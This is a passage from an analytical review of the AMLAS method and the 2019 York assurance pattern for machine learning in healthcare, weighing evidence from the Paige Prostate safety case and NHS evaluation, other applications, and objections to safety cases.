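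The survey deserves some credit for AMLAS because it supplied the properties that data and models should have, arranged by phase of development, and AMLAS follows those phases. The 2020 revision also drew on a 2019 paper about automated driving by Burton and colleagues, including Habli and Hawkins, so medical diagnosis was not the only starting point. Paterson worked on both the survey and the 2019 pattern, which makes it hard to separate the influence of one from the other.

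The structure of the arguments is better evidence of the link between the 2019 pattern and AMLAS than the reference lists. The claim points on data and model, the two-part data argument and the defence of the development strategy appear in both. Picardi, Hawkins, Paterson and Habli all helped to write AMLAS, so the missing citation is weak evidence that they started afresh. "Precursor" is accurate for stages 3 and 4, and for the idea that a claim about a model needs separate support for its context. The term would be misleading for the derivation of requirements from hazards, the compulsory robustness requirements or the deployment stage, which the 2019 pattern either left to the wider assurance case or mentioned only as possibilities.

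## What use in practice has shown, and the main objections

The 2019 pattern was published with little testing. Picardi and colleagues presented it to people who work on clinical safety, who responded favourably. This suggests that they could follow the argument and found it relevant, but it doesn't show that the pattern would help them recognise an unsafe system.

Direct use of the 2019 pattern seems to have been slight. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) knew of no other assurance case pattern for machine learning in healthcare. Yet they based their own safety case, for an artificial pancreas that measures blood glucose and doses insulin, on AMLAS and a pattern from another group. The other applications described below also use AMLAS or a method of their own, so they are at most indirect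 evidence about the 2019 pattern. Paterson and colleagues do not include the retinal system in their 2025 article's list of AMLAS applications, and they refer to the system only by citing the original study.

### A safety case for prostate biopsies

The most detailed medical example from York concerns Paige Prostate, a commercial system that helps pathologists find and grade cancer in prostate biopsies. Regulators had already cleared it for sale in Britain and Europe and approved its detection module in the United States. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examines what could still go wrong once a particular NHS hospital starts to use the system.

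The detection module labels each digital slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks the point most likely to be cancer and adds a tissue map that fades out everything it classes as benign. Another module proposes a Gleason score, which describes how aggressive the cancer looks, and estimates the tumour's length. Pathologists see these results only after they click a button, and they make the final diagnosis.

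Jia and colleagues mapped how a biopsy moves from the patient to the final report, and how data moves between the hospital's computers and Paige's. At each step they considered what would happen if an output were missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. A team of clinicians, machine-learning specialists and safety engineers then rated the eight resulting hazards.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Overall risk | Change since development |
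|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancerous slide not flagged | Low | Significant | Moderate | Unchanged, with an extra control |
| Benign slide flagged | Low | Significant | Moderate | Unchanged, with an extra control |
| Correct flag, but the marked point is benign | Low | Negligible | Minor | Reduced by the tissue map |
| Correct flag, but the map misses some of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor | More precise definition |
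| Correct flag, but the map also includes benign tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate | More precise definition |
| Correct flag, but the map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor | More precise definition |
| Correct flag, but the pathologist disagrees with the Gleason score | Medium | Moderate | Moderate | More precise definition |
| Late output | Low | Negligible | Minor | Unchanged |

Jia and colleagues conclude that they found new hazards that nobody could have identified during development. Paterson and colleagues repeat this claim and give the map that misses some of the tumour as their example. The comparison with Paige's hazard log supports a weaker claim. The log already contained the general hazard of false grading or quantification of cancer, and the four entries with "more precise definition" refine it. Three of the four concern the tissue map, which the British and European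 version had but the American one lacked. A careful developer could probably have identified those three without visiting a hospital.

The risk of attaching a result to the wrong patient is a better example of what the clinical setting adds. The hospital did not want Paige to receive patients' identities, so its software removed them before sending the slides and had to match the results to patients afterwards. To prevent mismatches, the hospital's IT specialists built a separate link to the results for each patient. Each of the three hospitals in the wider project connected the system differently, and one uploaded images once a day, so the risk of a mismatch probably differs between them.

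The Paige study supports the 2019 pattern's choice to leave the clinical setting (ACP1) to a wider case, because a developer in New York could hardly have predicted one hospital's rule about identities. The study also gives an idea of how much work this leaves for the wider case. Somebody had to map the workflow and find out how separate slides lead to a diagnosis, because the model's test results don't show either. An error on one slide, for example, may matter little if the patient's other slides are correct.

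The safety case is only an outline. Its main claim is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of deployment, and the case divides those risks by hazard and then by cause. All five claims at the lowest level are marked with a diamond, the symbol for an unfinished argument, because the wider evaluation and the hospital's safety team had yet to provide the evidence.

The ratings are expert judgements made without operational data, and at least one is questionable. In an earlier study without the tissue map, a pathologist correctly classed a slide as cancerous, then changed the answer to benign because the system flagged the slide but pointed to benign tissue. Jia and colleagues rate the severity of this hazard as negligible because the map now shows the other suspicious areas and they had seen no such mistake in the deployment. The map should make the mistake rarer, but a missed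 cancer would be just as serious.

The study cites AMLAS only as related work on development and doesn't cite the 2019 pattern. Paterson and colleagues count it as an application of AMLAS, and the two share authors and ideas. The study is better evidence for the value of analysing a clinical workflow than for the pattern or the six stages of AMLAS.

### The same system in daily use

The Paige safety case was part of a project called Articulate Pro. The project's main results appeared in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026), which followed 1,613 cases at three NHS hospitals, including 1,049 that pathologists reported using Paige. The pathologists first worked without the system to provide a baseline. After a short pilot, pathologists at two of the hospitals recorded their own diagnosis for each case, then looked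 at the system's output and settled important disagreements before signing the report. In the last phase, pathologists at all three hospitals could consult the system whenever they liked.

Among the 386 cases with a recorded first diagnosis, 21 reports (5.4 per cent) changed after the pathologist saw the system's output. Nineteen of these were changes of grade, and five of the 21 could have affected treatment. It is unclear whether all 21 changes were improvements, because there was no expert panel to provide a reference diagnosis, and the second pathologist who helped to settle a disagreement could see both the first opinion and the system's output.

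The effects on workload come from comparing the baseline with the last phase.

| Hospital | Average time to report | Cases needing extra stains |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30.1 hours shorter | From 38.9 to 24.1 per cent |
| B | 6.4 hours longer, not significant | From 25.7 to 14.0 per cent |
| C | 28.9 hours shorter, not significant | From 40.0 to 20.7 per cent |

The drop in extra stains is the more convincing result, because it appears at all three hospitals and remains after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses. But the study was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the two years could have contributed to either result.

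Articulate Pro tested the tool in use but not the argument method, because no hospital went without a safety case for comparison, and Browning and colleagues only refer readers to the separate publication. They also did not follow patients' later health, so the University of Oxford's title, *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis*, claims somewhat more than they measured.

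The study supplies some of the figures that the safety case lacked. The system flagged 22 of 65 benign cases in the phase with recorded diagnoses and 13 of 127 in the last phase. The safety case rates the probability of a false flag on a slide as low, which the team defined as "unlikely to happen, rare, remote". A case has eight or nine slides on average and a single false flag marks the whole case, so the rate per slide must be lower than the rate per case. If errors on different slides were independent, the system would have falsely flagged roughly one benign slide in 20 in the first of these phases and one in 80 in the last. Those rates seem closer to "medium", which the team defined as possible but not frequent.

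In the earlier phase, the system also failed to flag 11 cases that the final report classed as cancer or suspicious. Nine were a type of inconclusive finding that its developers had not trained it to classify, but two were cancers.

The safety case relies on the pathologist's own judgement to control most of these errors, and one of the 21 changed reports shows why this reliance needs monitoring. A pathologist noticed a tiny spot, thought it was probably benign, and waited to see whether the system would flag it. It did, and the report changed to low-grade cancer. According to Browning and colleagues, the pathologist would have ordered the extra stain if the system had not been available. If the system had missed the spot, the patient might therefore have been worse off than without the system. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how pathologists' behaviour changes with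 the system, and recommend regular audits of disagreements.

### What people found hard about AMLAS

According to Paterson and colleagues, the hardest part of applying AMLAS to a sepsis system was deciding what counts as unsafe. The system, called the AI Clinician, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Festor and colleagues, who carried out the study, had trouble with the first two stages, scoping and safety requirements, because intensive care is complex and uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatments together before they could work out how the model might contribute to one.

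Borg and colleagues independently applied AMLAS to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. They stressed the importance of context and safety requirements, especially in combination with simulation, and the need to iterate between stages. Their account suggests that most of the difficulty comes before model training, in the area that the 2019 pattern left to the wider assurance case.

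For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers. One makes a system that reads mammograms, and the other makes one that predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned hospital care. Both companies thought they could follow AMLAS, but neither was deriving requirements for its model from the hazards of the whole system. They mostly inferred safety from performance scores. The mammogram company said that "if the model is more accurate with its binary decision it is safer", but added that overall safety depends on more than such scores and that its deployment methods cover the rest.

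The company that predicts hospital care also said that extra data for a hidden verification set might be hard to obtain, and that engineers could see safety work as a distraction from their main job. Both companies would have preferred software to fill in most of the logs. Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS is suitable for healthcare with supplementary guidance, but criticised it for having no stage after deployment. Their review is a useful account of what manufacturers do, but it is a weak test of AMLAS because it covers only two companies, nobody built a safety case, and Habli, who helped to write the method, is a co-author.

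NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, lists tasks that clinicians should take part in, such as describing the clinical pathway and checking the data. It also warns manufacturers that a model with high overall performance may still be unsafe, because a good overall score may hide failures on rare conditions. It says manufacturers should set a requirement for data drift, the gradual divergence of live data from the training data, and agree with the hospital who will monitor the model.

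Some of the guidance no longer matches AMLAS. It refers manufacturers to claim G6.3 for monitoring and claim G6.8 for modifications. In the 2025 version, G6.3 is about integration testing, monitoring falls under G6.4, and there is no G6.8. A manufacturer who used the two documents together could easily put the monitoring plan under the wrong claim.

Separately from AMLAS, two NHS standards require a clinical safety case. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy their products. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* is meant to keep both practical as technology and clinical practice change.

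### Objections to the method

Critics of safety cases worry that a tidy argument can hide weak evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wanted analysts to try to show that it is unsafe. A well-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

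The artificial pancreas study shows with unusual openness how weak evidence could end up in a neat diagram. Bagheri and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated patients to predict blood glucose 30 minutes ahead. Its typical error was 3.03 milligrams per decilitre, well within their limit of 12. They then used formal verification to check whether its predictions were consistent with basic physiology, for example that insulin lowers glucose and a large meal raises it. With their initial ranges and limits, the network violated every property they checked, which an assessor could not have known from the accuracy score alone.

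Bagheri and colleagues then narrowed the conditions by trial and error until some of the properties held. One property, about the effect of a meal, held when all the earlier glucose readings were exactly 180 but failed when they could vary between 180 and 183. They report this openly, but a less scrupulous author could cite only the successful checks, and the diagram would look just as convincing. They also judge their own data generously, counting as met a requirement to include patients with frequent high and low glucose, although only 0.25 per cent of the samples were outside the normal range.

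Defenders of the pattern can reply that a test score alone hides at least as much, and that a claim point gives the assessor a specific place to ask how the author chose the limits. Parts of the York method also do what Leveson wants. The Paige team started from ways the system could fail, and AMLAS calls for verification data that the developers have never seen. These are good safeguards, but they only work if the assessor can see the failed checks as well as the successful ones and is independent enough to reject the case.

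Another objection is that an argument about one component will miss hazards that arise from the whole system. Paterson and colleagues largely accept this. They see the link from system hazards to model requirements as a strength of AMLAS, but say AMLAS must be combined with guidance on the wider system, including separate York guidance for autonomous systems in complex environments. Their 2025 deployment pattern also includes a claim about managing violated assumptions throughout the system's life, which partly answers the complaint from Laher and colleagues. In practice, though, the two manufacturers had not linked the system to the model, and a hospital that receives a finished model argument may mistake it for the whole safety case.

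The least well answered objection is that nobody has shown that the pattern leads to better decisions. The published applications show that specialists can fill in AMLAS and that doing so raises sensible questions, but none compares decisions made with and without it. Researchers could test this on a small scale by giving two groups of assessors the same evidence about a model, with some deliberate flaws in it. One group would use the pattern and the other would not, and the researchers would count the flaws each group found. Paterson and colleagues are running further case studies, but they expect these to give qualitative insights into whether AMLAS is workable and produces a clear safety case, which would leave its effect on decisions unknown.

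*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional safety cases depend on a stable system with known ways of failing, which is a problem for newer kinds of AI. Developers of generative AI often discover what a model can do only after training it, and a company that builds on someone else's model may not control when it changes. Paige Prostate fits the traditional assumptions much better, because its algorithm stays fixed after release and produces a few defined outputs. Lee and colleagues keep the safety case but offer templates for arguments that developers update as they learn more about a model.

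Paterson and colleagues state that AMLAS is mainly for traditional components, such as neural networks that classify images, rather than large language models. It is primarily for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and for perception and prediction tasks. Extending it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, needs further work, even though the AI Clinician uses this kind of learning.

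Picardi and colleagues list three questions that remain open even for supervised learning. The rural hospital would face all three: how to define precise measures for safety requirements, how to justify the desired properties of the data on safety grounds, and how to monitor whether the requirements and evidence remain valid in use.
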